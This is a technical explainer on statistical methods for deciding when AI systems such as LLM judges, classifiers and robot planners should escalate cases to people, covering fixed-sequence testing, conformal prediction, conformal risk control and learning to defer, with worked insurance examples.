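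The insurer can safely use the full δ for each test because it stops at the first failure. A threshold is bad if its true selective risk is above α. The insurer can certify a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, so the chance of certifying any bad threshold is also at most δ.

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold has a true selective risk of at most α, provided that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The probability is over the draw of the calibration data. If 1,000 insurers with the same distribution of claims each drew their own sample and used δ = 0.05, we would expect at most 50 of them to choose a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds α. Those insurers could not tell this from their own samples, and δ does not limit how far their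 risk exceeds α.

Individual batches can also have high error rates even when the guarantee holds. If the true selective risk is 5%, the next 100 automatic decisions have about a one in eight chance of containing eight or more errors. The guarantee also covers only a single run of the procedure, so an insurer that repeats the test every week as new labels arrive needs anytime-valid bounds, which allow for repeated looks at the data.

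### *Trust or Escalate*: a cascade of AI judges

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied fixed-sequence testing to language models that judge which of two responses to the same request is better. A model's choice counts as right if it matches the human label, or the majority choice where several people labelled the pair.

The system tries cheaper judges first, starting every case with Mistral-7B, a small open model. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if confidence is still too low, to GPT-4-turbo. The system abstains if GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low. "Escalate" in the paper's title therefore means passing a case to a stronger model. An organisation could send the abstentions to people, but the experiments did not include that step.

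Each judge has its own threshold, set using only the calibration cases that earlier judges had passed on. The error rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's does. Because each judge is tested at δ/3, the chance of that is at most δ.

Jung and colleagues measured confidence with a method they call simulated annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of one human annotator's preferences, and average the probabilities it assigns to each response. The larger average is the confidence score. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, the method reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

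Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from averaging over several prompts with examples, rather than from imitating particular people. When the researchers replaced the annotators' preferences with random labels, the calibration error was still only 0.113. This is convenient for organisations that have only one label per case.

The main test used TL;DR, a data set of summaries of online posts. The researchers set the target at 90% agreement with people and δ at 0.1, and drew 500 items for calibration. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement on the test items reached 90%.

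| Method | Acceptance rate | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.90 with no testing | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, loosest threshold with under 10% observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method shows why the margin for chance matters. It used the calibration data but treated the observed error rate as the true rate, and it missed the target in more than half the runs. The tested cascade missed the target in about 9% of runs while accepting only two percentage points fewer cases. The comparison is imperfect because one method used GPT-4-turbo alone and the other used three judges.

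Results on two sets of chatbot conversations were similar. On ChatArena, with an 85% target, the cascade judged 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of those judgments. On Auto-J, with an 80% target and 392 calibration items, the cascade judged 42.6% of cases and met the target in 90.2% of runs. The researchers also set thresholds on ChatArena responses from one group of chatbots and tested them on responses from another. The cascade still met every target they tried in more than 90% of runs.

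The cascade can save money, but running simulated annotators offsets much of the saving. With five simulated annotators, the ChatArena cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one, it cost about two-thirds as much as GPT-4-turbo and judged 60.9% of cases, compared with 63.2% with five.

Jung and colleagues also asked three to five people to judge each of 600 ChatArena cases. An average of 90% of people sided with the majority on cases the system judged, compared with 82% on cases where it abstained. The system was abstaining on cases that people also find hard, which is reassuring about the confidence score. But a single human reviewer would often disagree with the majority on the cases an organisation would send to a person.

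All three models are now old, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve, but the testing procedure does not depend on the model.

### Whether risk has to fall as confidence rises

Sources differ on whether fixed-sequence testing requires selective risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises. Jung and colleagues write that they can use the method because the risk is nearly monotonic, meaning that it tends to fall as the threshold rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) treats monotonicity as an assumption behind the guarantee and shows that it can fail. In its plots for GPT-4, agreement with people did not always rise with confidence, even with simulated annotators. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* also introduces fixed-sequence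 testing as an improvement for monotone losses.

The guarantee doesn't need this assumption. The argument about the earliest bad threshold works for any sequence, whether the true risk rises, falls or fluctuates. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that any order gives valid error control as long as the user chooses it without looking at the calibration data. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) bases its proof on the same argument. Jung and colleagues' proof may have added to the confusion, because it establishes the bound for one threshold and then applies it to the selected threshold without accounting for the selection.

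A score that ranks cases badly lowers the acceptance rate instead. Suppose the insurer had 300 more calibration claims on top of its 10,000, all for motorcycles and all scored 0.99, and the AI got 24 of them wrong. With a 6% target, a sequence of tests that starts at 0.99 stops there, because the observed error rate is 8%. The guarantee would still hold, but the insurer would have to escalate every claim, even though the 0.90 threshold would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the sequence and dividing δ among them, which would let the insurer test lower thresholds even though 0.99 fails.

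Jin and colleagues solve this by training a better score. They prompt the judge with many sets of example preferences and feed the resulting probabilities into a small neural network. The network learns from pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it did not, to score the first higher than the second by some margin. A wider margin separates the cases more clearly but is harder to achieve, so the training procedure adjusts the margin as it goes.

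Jin and colleagues report that the learned score met target agreement levels more often than earlier scores, while accepting a competitive share of cases. This seems to conflict with the proof, since fixed-sequence testing should succeed in at least 1 − δ of runs with any score. The way researchers count successes may explain the discrepancy. In one of Jung and colleagues' comparisons, Mistral-7B accepted 0.0% of cases and had a success rate of 0.0%, so a run that accepts nothing apparently counts as a failure. If Jin and colleagues counted the same way, a better score would raise the success rate by preventing such runs.

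### *SCOPE* and the cost of dropping δ

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) criticises the binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing for rejecting too many cases. Its alternative draws on conformal risk control, a method for bounding average losses. For each threshold, it computes a total over the accepted calibration cases, subtracting α for each right answer and adding 1 − α for each wrong one. The user picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower.

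For w errors in n accepted cases, this condition is equivalent to (w + 1)/n ≤ α. Six errors in 200 cases therefore meet a 3.5% target, while the lowest target the binomial bound supports is 5.8%. With no errors, 20 cases are enough for a 5% target, while the binomial bound requires 59.

The method needs fewer cases because it has no δ. Its guarantee holds only on average over all possible calibration samples, so it doesn't limit how often one organisation ends up with a threshold that is too loose. Badshah and colleagues tested it with four open models on 2,000 pairs of responses from each of three benchmarks, over 1,000 random splits. With a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, which suggests that a large share of the individual runs exceeded the target.

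Even the average guarantee can fail. Suppose an AI is wrong half the time regardless of its confidence, the target error rate is 10%, and there are ten calibration cases. The method accepts nothing unless all ten answers are right, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. When they are, it accepts every new case, so the error rate among accepted cases is 50%, although the theorem puts it at 10% or less. The practical harm is small because people would almost always receive every case, but the theorem as Badshah and colleagues state it does not hold for every AI.

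*SCOPE* also includes a confidence score that takes two runs of the model, compared with five for simulated annotators. AI judges often favour whichever response comes first, so the method runs the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averages the two probabilities. If the judgment changes with the order, the average moves towards 50% and the case counts as uncertain. Badshah and colleagues found that this score usually separated right from wrong judgments better than simulated annotators did.

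*SCOPE* reports that its method accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgments as simple baselines at the same target risk. The main baselines were judging everything, trusting the raw confidence score, and tuning a threshold without a correction. None of these used a binomial bound, so the figure does not measure how much an organisation gains by giving up δ.

### Searching the web before asking a person

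*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the binomial bound for a different task, in which a judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The system applies a second threshold to the new verdict and flags the case for human review if the judge is still uncertain. The study did not carry out the human review.

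With a 20% target and the open model Qwen3-8B as both judge and answerer, the second attempt raised the acceptance rate from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts. Most of the rise on HotpotQA came from the change of prompt, since the acceptance rate still reached 57% when the researchers used the second prompt without the search results. At a 5% target, the same judge accepted almost nothing on either data set, even with search.

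These acceptance rates do not come with the full guarantee. Two thresholds have no obvious order from strict to loose, so Badshah and colleagues searched every pair of observed scores, up to a million pairs with 1,000 calibration cases, and kept the pair that accepted the most cases. The binomial bound is valid for a pair chosen in advance, but not for one selected by this search. They acknowledge this in an appendix and give results with a Bonferroni correction.

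| Data set | 10% target: uncorrected | 10% target: corrected | 20% target: uncorrected | 20% target: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |

Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases. They also found that the average error rate stayed at or below the target without it, even when they repeated the web searches three months later and got substantially different pages. This is good evidence for these data sets, but it doesn't prove that the error rate would stay within the target on a new one. A user who needs that proof could follow Angelopoulos and colleagues, who use part of the labelled data to choose a promising order and the rest for fixed-sequence testing in that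 order. This leaves fewer labelled cases for testing but avoids dividing δ by a million.

The acceptance rate also depends on how the answers are labeled. In the main experiments, another language model decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. With these labels and a 15% target, a larger judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 56% of cases on Natural Questions. When a label of "correct" required an exact match in wording, it accepted none, because many correct answers with different wording counted as wrong. All of these methods bound the rate of disagreement with the labels, so an insurer whose experts share the AI's mistakes could certify an error rate lower than the true one.

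## Escalating when a conformal prediction set leaves more than one answer

Conformal prediction turns an AI's scores into a prediction set for each case. If the set contains more than one answer, the system sends the case and the set to a person. Each set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, so up to a share α of all sets, including escalated ones, may miss it.

### Building the set

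The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. It has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher the worse answer y fits case x. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gives to y.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, calculate the score of the right answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the one at rank k, counting from the smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This score is the cut-off, q̂.
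4. For a new case, score every possible answer and return all those with a score of q̂ or lower.

Suppose an insurer's AI chooses among four outcomes and gives a claim these probabilities: pay in full 0.55, pay in part 0.30, refuse 0.10, investigate 0.05. If each answer's score is one minus its probability and the cut-off is 0.80, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.20 to stay in the set. Two answers pass, so the claim goes to a claims handler, who chooses between full and partial payment.

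A smaller α requires more calibration cases for rank k to exist. With α = 1%, the insurer needs at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the method returns every possible answer.

### Why the set usually contains the right answer

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Add the score of the new case's right answer to the n calibration scores and suppose that no two are equal. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no higher than q̂, which happens when its rank is k or lower. Therefore

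P(the set contains the right answer) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up makes k / (n + 1) exceed 1 − α by less than 1 / (n + 1). Tied scores can only raise coverage further. The proof does not depend on how accurate the model is or what its scores mean, but the model must be fixed before calibration starts.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, and set coverage averages exactly 90% over all the calibration samples the insurer might have drawn. Set coverage varies from sample to sample, following a Beta(90, 10) distribution with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of samples give set coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

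### The case for set size as a trigger

Set size can trigger escalation for any model that scores its answers, and the coverage guarantee assumes only that cases are exchangeable. If the scores are poor, the sets are larger and more cases go to humans, but the sets still contain the correct answer at the target rate.

A nonconformity score can be computed even when a system reveals no probabilities. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks the system the same question several times (for example, ten), groups answers that mean the same thing and ranks them by frequency. The score is the rank of the right answer. A weaker system tends to rank the right answer lower, so it needs larger prediction sets. If the right answer never appears among the samples, no set of sampled answers can contain it.

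A prediction set also shows the reviewer which answers remain, while a low confidence score indicates only that the AI is unsure. This helps most when there are many possible answers and the set rules out most of them. If a claim can only be approved or refused, a set containing both answers gives the claims handler no more information than a request for review.

### KnowNo: a robot that asks for help

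In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used the size of the prediction set to decide when a robot should consult a person. In their system, KnowNo, a language model reads a description of the scene and an instruction, then proposes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and asks the model to pick one by letter. The model's probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores. Using letters avoids having to compare whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

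In one example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls. The model gives the plastic one a score of 0.44 and the metal one 0.41. Both scores are above the required 0.21, so both bowls are in the prediction set, and the robot asks which one the person means. It acts without asking only if the set has exactly one member.

Ren and colleagues wanted to use one calibration sample for all later tasks, so a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration samples was not enough. They used 400 labelled scenarios and made the calibration stricter, so that the target would hold with 99% probability over the draw of those scenarios. By the Beta formula, a 15% failure target then requires calibrating to a failure rate of about 11%.

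Tasks with several steps need a different calibration. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of producing a set that contains the right action, all ten sets would do so only about 60% of the time. The steps also depend on one another, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. The robot applies the resulting cut-off at every step. If the lowest probability meets the cut-off, all the others do too, so the target applies to the whole sequence.

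In the calibration sequences, every earlier action is treated as correct. A real task matches them as long as each prediction set contains the correct action and the person picks it. When several actions are acceptable, such as fetching either of two sodas, the label is the one with the highest score. In tasks with several steps, the person has to choose that action.

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on simulated blocks and bowls, with instructions that were vague about an object, a number or a position. They ran 200 trials for each method with a target success rate of 85%, and KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The main comparison was Simple Set, which adds actions to its set in order of confidence until their total probability reaches a chosen level. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set at some success rates.

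They then used real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with 50 trials each for KnowNo and Simple Set. A mobile robot carried out single-step tasks in an office kitchen. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans so that they could compare how much help each method needed.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
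|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food: Simple Set | tuned | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food: no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | tuned | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot detects the objects correctly or carries out the action successfully. Replacing the original language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5 made the scores worse, because GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E. The rate of correct plans stayed at 87% because the system asked for help in 86% of the kitchen scenarios instead of 67%.

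The success rate also depends on the person the robot asks. Ren and colleagues assume that this person always picks the right action if the set contains it, and otherwise halts the robot. If people chose wrongly in one in ten of the kitchen requests, the rate of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target. Only experiments with people can measure how often they choose wrongly.

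### How often a single answer can be wrong

An insurer that automates single-answer sets might expect α to limit the error rate on those decisions. It does not. A wrong single answer is one way for a set to miss the right answer, so wrong single answers make up at most α of all cases. The selective risk divides them by the single-answer cases alone:

selective risk = P(one answer, and it is wrong) / P(one answer) ≤ α / P(one answer).

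If α = 10% and 40% of cases get single-answer sets, up to 25% of the automated decisions can be wrong. In 1,000 claims, that would be 100 errors among 400 automated decisions. The other 600 sets would all contain the right answer, so overall coverage would be exactly 90%.

With only two possible answers, this worst case is typical. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so every miss comes from a single-answer set, unless some sets are empty. If the scores have no ties, the selective risk is then almost exactly α divided by the share of single-answer sets. With more possible answers, some misses occur in sets that go to people, so the selective risk is lower than this ratio.

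The bound can be loose. In KnowNo's kitchen trials, the robot acted without help in 33% of scenarios, and the failure target was 15% across all scenarios. The guarantee therefore allows up to 45% of the robot's unaided plans to be wrong, though the actual rate may have been far lower.

Lowering α produces fewer misses but also fewer single-answer sets, so the insurer can't work out in advance which α gives a selective risk of, say, 5%. The table shows the results for the 10,000 labelled claims from the earlier example, assuming new claims follow the same proportions.

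| α | Probability an answer needs | Sets with one answer | Sets with both | Empty sets | Wrong single answers | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | none | 100% |
| 2% | 0.10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 100 (2.0%) | 99.0% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 400 (5.0%) | 96.0% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 9,200 | 800 | 0 | 700 (7.6%) | 93.0% |
| 15% | 0.60 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,020 (10.2%) | 89.8% |
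| 20% | 0.75 | 9,200 | 0 | 800 | 700 (7.6%) | 85.0% |

The selective risk stays at or below α in this table only because the insurer has four coarse score bands, and the resulting ties raise set coverage above its target. At α = 15%, the AI decides every claim, and its base error rate of 10.2% already meets the target. An α above the base error rate therefore gives no reason to escalate. At α = 1%, the insurer has to escalate every claim, because 1% of its claims are confident mistakes in the top band.

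### What an empty set means

A set is empty when even the AI's most probable answer fails the cut-off. At α = 20% in the table, the cut-off is a probability of 0.75, and 800 claims have no answer that reaches it. This happens because the AI is more accurate than the target requires. If every set contained only the most probable answer, set coverage would be 89.8%, so the method can leave the least certain sets empty and still reach 80%.

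An empty set therefore does not mean that every answer is wrong or that the case is unlike the calibration data. The AI's top-ranked answer is right on 60% of those 800 claims. The same claims receive both answers at α = 10%, and they need human review just as much when the set is empty. A system that automates every set with fewer than two answers would let the AI decide them with a 40% error rate. Its set coverage would still be valid, because replacing an empty set with the AI's top-ranked answer cannot lower coverage.

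When sets can be empty, the smallest average set size does not always mean the least human help. KnowNo measures help by average set size, and Ren and colleagues cite a proof that their cut-off minimises this average if the model's probabilities are exactly right. At α = 20%, the insurer's average set size is 0.92, yet people receive 800 claims. Returning the AI's most probable answer every time would also meet the target, with an average set size of 1 and no escalations.

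### Conformal risk control

Several methods replace set coverage with a quantity closer to what a user cares about. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) bounds the average of a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. If a claim involves several damaged items, for example, the loss could be the share of them that the AI's list omits. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) uses this kind of loss, called the false negative rate, along with others.

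The user has a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, for example by enlarging the sets. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration case i. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown but can't be more than 1. Suppose the insurer could see the new case's loss and chose the lowest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses was at most α. Exchangeability means that the new case's expected loss at that setting would be at most α. The insurer's actual setting is at least as cautious, because the insurer calculates it as if the new case's loss were 1. If more caution never increases a loss, the expected loss at the actual setting is also at most α.

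Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new case. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, the method is identical to split conformal prediction.

The guarantee depends on the condition that more caution never increases a loss. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition matters because it keeps the chosen setting stable when one case is added or removed. The guarantee in *SCOPE* can fail because the method does not meet this condition, since its total rises when a stricter threshold drops a right answer.

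*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves the basic method, and any other valid procedure of its type, while still assuming only exchangeability.

### Conformal abstention for language models

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied conformal risk control to a language model that may abstain from answering. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) gives the loss as 1 if the model answers incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the confidence threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases this loss.

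The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, again on average over calibration samples. For the insurer, a 5% target allows up to 499 automatic errors among its 10,000 calibration claims. A threshold of 0.75 would produce 700 errors and a threshold of 0.90 produces 400, so the AI decides only the 8,000 claims scored 0.90 or more. Its errors are 4% of all claims but 5% of the claims it decides. A model that answered only a tenth of its questions could get half of those answers wrong and still meet the 5% target.

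This may still be the right quantity for some users. If people decide every case they receive correctly, the bound applies to the whole operation's final error rate. An insurer that wants to limit its total number of wrong decisions could use it. A customer whose claim the AI has just decided would care more about the selective risk.

Free-text answers also need a rule for whether an answer matches the reference, and that rule may have its own threshold. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* proposes choosing both thresholds with one calibration sample.

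### Selective conformal risk control

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) bounds the average loss among accepted cases, using one threshold to accept cases and another to build their prediction sets. But selection can break exchangeability if the calibration cases determine the acceptance threshold and the new case does not, because the accepted cases are then not all treated the same way.

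In one version, SCRC-T, the acceptance threshold depends on the confidence scores of both the calibration cases and the new case. The threshold would be the same whichever case was the new one, so the accepted cases remain exchangeable. The system has to recalculate the threshold for each new case. The resulting bound holds in expectation.

The published version of SCRC-T rounds the permitted number of calibration errors up, whereas conformal risk control rounds it down, so with m accepted calibration cases the average loss can exceed α by up to 1 / (m + 1). The algorithm also searches for the acceptance threshold that gives the smallest sets, using labels that only the calibration cases have. The theorem does not cover this search because it requires a threshold that is fixed or chosen by a rule that treats all cases alike.

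The other version, SCRC-I, calculates the acceptance threshold once from the calibration data. Xu and colleagues claim that its bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample. The proof does not establish this, because it takes a bound on the average over all calibration samples and applies it to the particular sample drawn. A user who needs a high-probability bound on selective risk can use fixed-sequence testing instead.

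Accepted cases may also have several possible answers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Xu and colleagues accepted 70% of cases with α = 10%, and their prediction sets averaged about 2.5 classes. If the system escalated every set with more than one answer to people, the error rate on the remaining cases could again exceed α.

| Method | Quantity with a bound of α | How the bound holds |
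|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Share of all sets that miss the right answer | In expectation |
| KnowNo | Share of all tasks with a set that misses the right action | With probability 1 − δ |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss over all cases | In expectation |
| Conformal abstention | Wrong automatic answers as a share of all cases | In expectation |
| SCRC-T | Average loss among accepted cases | In expectation, for a fixed or symmetric threshold |
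| SCRC-I | Average loss among accepted cases | Claimed with probability 1 − δ |

### A test on debating language models

Conformal Social Choice, a method by Wang and colleagues in a study listed by ICML 2026, also uses set size to decide when a group of language models should hand over a question. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds, and each saw a summary of the others' reasoning from the previous round. The system averaged the three models' stated probabilities with equal weights and applied split conformal prediction to the averages. It treated an empty set as an anomaly that needed a full review.

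The main data came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, most with ten options. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions in each of eight subjects for calibration and the other half, 4,158 in total, for testing.

The models initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions, and after debating they all agreed on a wrong answer for 469 of them (24%). Including questions where they agreed from the start, they all agreed on a wrong answer for 586 questions in the final round. A system that acts whenever its models agree would act on all 586 wrong answers.

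With α = 5%, the final prediction set had more than one answer for 480 of the 586 questions (82%). It also had more than one answer for 32% of the 3,434 questions where the models agreed on the right answer, so the method would send many correct answers to people. The results varied widely by subject.

| Subject | Share resolved with one answer | Unanimous wrong answers flagged | Unanimous right answers flagged |
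|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.2% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 87.2% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 52.6% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 34.2% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 6.2% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

The second column counts questions that reached a single answer in any round, while the other two columns cover only the final round. In law, the method flagged almost every question, right or wrong, so catching most of the errors there is weak evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Excluding law, it flagged 76% of the unanimous wrong answers and 25% of the unanimous right ones.

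In mathematics, by contrast, the method escalated too little. A majority vote after the debate was right on 94.2% of questions, so the method could reach 95% set coverage with very few escalations, and it didn't escalate 31 of the 35 questions on which the models agreed on a wrong answer. Catching those errors requires a smaller α, but this can escalate too many questions. At α = 1%, the average set for law questions had 9.2 answers in the final round, and no law question was ever narrowed to a single answer. Debate made this worse in most subjects. As the models grew more confident, the right answer's probability fell almost to zero on the questions they still got wrong, so a set that included it had to include nearly every other answer too.

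Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy when the system stops at the first round that leaves one answer, a policy their guarantee does not cover. Accuracy on questions resolved before the final round ranged from 90.0% to 96.8% across subjects. The largest gain over stopping at unanimous agreement was in law, where accuracy rose from 67.9% to 90.0%. But the 90.0% is based on about 30 questions, three of which the system got wrong, while stopping at agreement resolved 88% of the law questions, so the two figures cover different sets of questions. Wang and colleagues call the gain a selection effect, not an improvement in reasoning.

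On LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning with four options per question, the system resolved 26% of the questions, and 10.8% of its early answers were wrong. This error rate is more than twice α, although set coverage was about 96% in the final round.

Set coverage on MMLU-Pro was close to its target, averaging between 94.4% and 95.6% in each subject and round over 20 random splits of the data. When the researchers replaced Qwen-3 with Amazon Nova Pro, set coverage in physics fell to between 90.5% and 92.6%. Coverage in one random split of that size has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points, so chance does not easily explain the shortfall.

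A plain confidence threshold worked about as well as the prediction sets. Escalating whenever the highest average probability was below 0.95 flagged 79% of the unanimous errors and 27% of the unanimous right answers, compared with 82% and 32% for the sets. In mathematics, the threshold flagged 60% of the unanimous errors and 6% of the right answers, while the sets flagged 11% of the unanimous errors. Wang and colleagues accept that simple thresholds are competitive, but argue that prediction sets have the advantages of a coverage guarantee and a list of the remaining answers. In law, however, that list still had an average of seven of the ten options at α = 5%.

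## Escalating when a person would do better than the AI

Escalating a case helps only if the person who receives it is more likely to be right than the AI, which the AI's uncertainty alone can't show. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a melanoma that lacks pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the patient is better off with the model's answer, however unsure the model is. People and AI can also have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early fibrosis.

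Uncertainty is still a useful trigger when people do better than the AI on the cases it is uncertain about. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this on chest X-rays with signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. The AI alone was right on 84.7% of X-rays and a physician alone on 80.8%. When the AI passed its uncertain cases to the physician, accuracy was 86.9%, so the physician must have done better on those cases despite being less accurate overall. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

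### The cost rule with a fallible reviewer

Let h be the reviewer's error rate on cases like the one in question, and suppose a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the AI's. This adds h · c_e to the expected cost of escalating a case, so escalation is cheaper when

p < 1 − c_r / c_e − h.

With a review cost of 15 and an error cost of 100, the threshold is 0.85 − h, where h is the reviewers' error rate. If reviewers err on 8% of the claims in the 0.75 confidence band, the threshold is 0.77 and people should decide those claims. If they err on 12%, the threshold is 0.73 and the AI should decide them.

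The insurer can't use its reviewers' average error rate for h, because claims that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Jung and colleagues, for example, found that people agreed with each other less on the cases their AI judges declined. Suppose the insurer's reviewers have the following error rates:

| Confidence score | Claims | AI error rate | Reviewer error rate | Errors prevented per 100 reviews |
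|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5,000 | 2% | 3% | −1 |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 1,200 | 25% | 8% | 17 |
| 0.60 | 800 | 40% | 30% | 10 |

At these costs, reviews are worthwhile only if they prevent more than 15 errors per 100, which they do only in the 0.75 band. Escalating that band alone gives a total cost of 99,600. Chow's threshold of 0.85 would also escalate the 0.60 band and raise the total to 103,600, more than the 102,000 it costs to let the AI decide everything.

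The rule therefore leaves the most doubtful claims with an AI that gets 40% of them wrong. That is the cheaper of the two options, but the insurer might do better to ask the customer for more documents or hire a specialist.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer fits this comparison to data. For each training case i, let a_i be the AI's prediction, d_i the person's decision and y_i the right answer. Let s_i be 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if it does not. Madras and colleagues minimise a joint loss:

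Σ_i [(1 − s_i) · ℓ(y_i, a_i) + s_i · ℓ(y_i, d_i) + s_i · γ].

The system's loss is the AI's loss on the cases it keeps, plus the person's loss and a penalty γ on each case it passes on. If the person's loss were the same on every case, it and γ would add up to a single constant, as in Chow's rule. Ignoring the person's strengths therefore amounts, in effect, to assuming that the person is equally good at every case.

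In the more flexible version of the method, the decision to escalate depends on the features of the case as well as the AI's prediction. This lets the system learn that people are unreliable on a particular group of cases, which a threshold on confidence alone can't do.

Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers. One test used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. They made a simulated judge unreliable on younger defendants by reversing 30% of its predictions about them. Learning to defer sent the judge relatively more older defendants' cases, and at each escalation rate it was more accurate than a method that ignored the judge's strengths. The best combinations of judge and AI were also more accurate than either alone. But the simulated judge used data on whether each defendant went on to reoffend violently, which no real judge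 could know, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much the method would help in real courts.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that a version of this loss for more than two answers can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. In their image experiment, a model trained with that version learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant.

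Their alternative treats "defer" as one more answer the network can give, with its own share of the softmax output. If q_y is the share for the right answer, q_defer the share for "defer" and m the expert's answer, the loss on one case is

−log q_y − 1[m = y] · log q_defer,

where 1[m = y] equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training always raises the share of the right answer, but raises the share of "defer" only on cases the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each answer's share becomes proportional to its probability of being right, and the share of "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's probability of being right. The system escalates if "defer" has the largest share. A loss is called consistent if minimising it leads to the best possible rule in this way.

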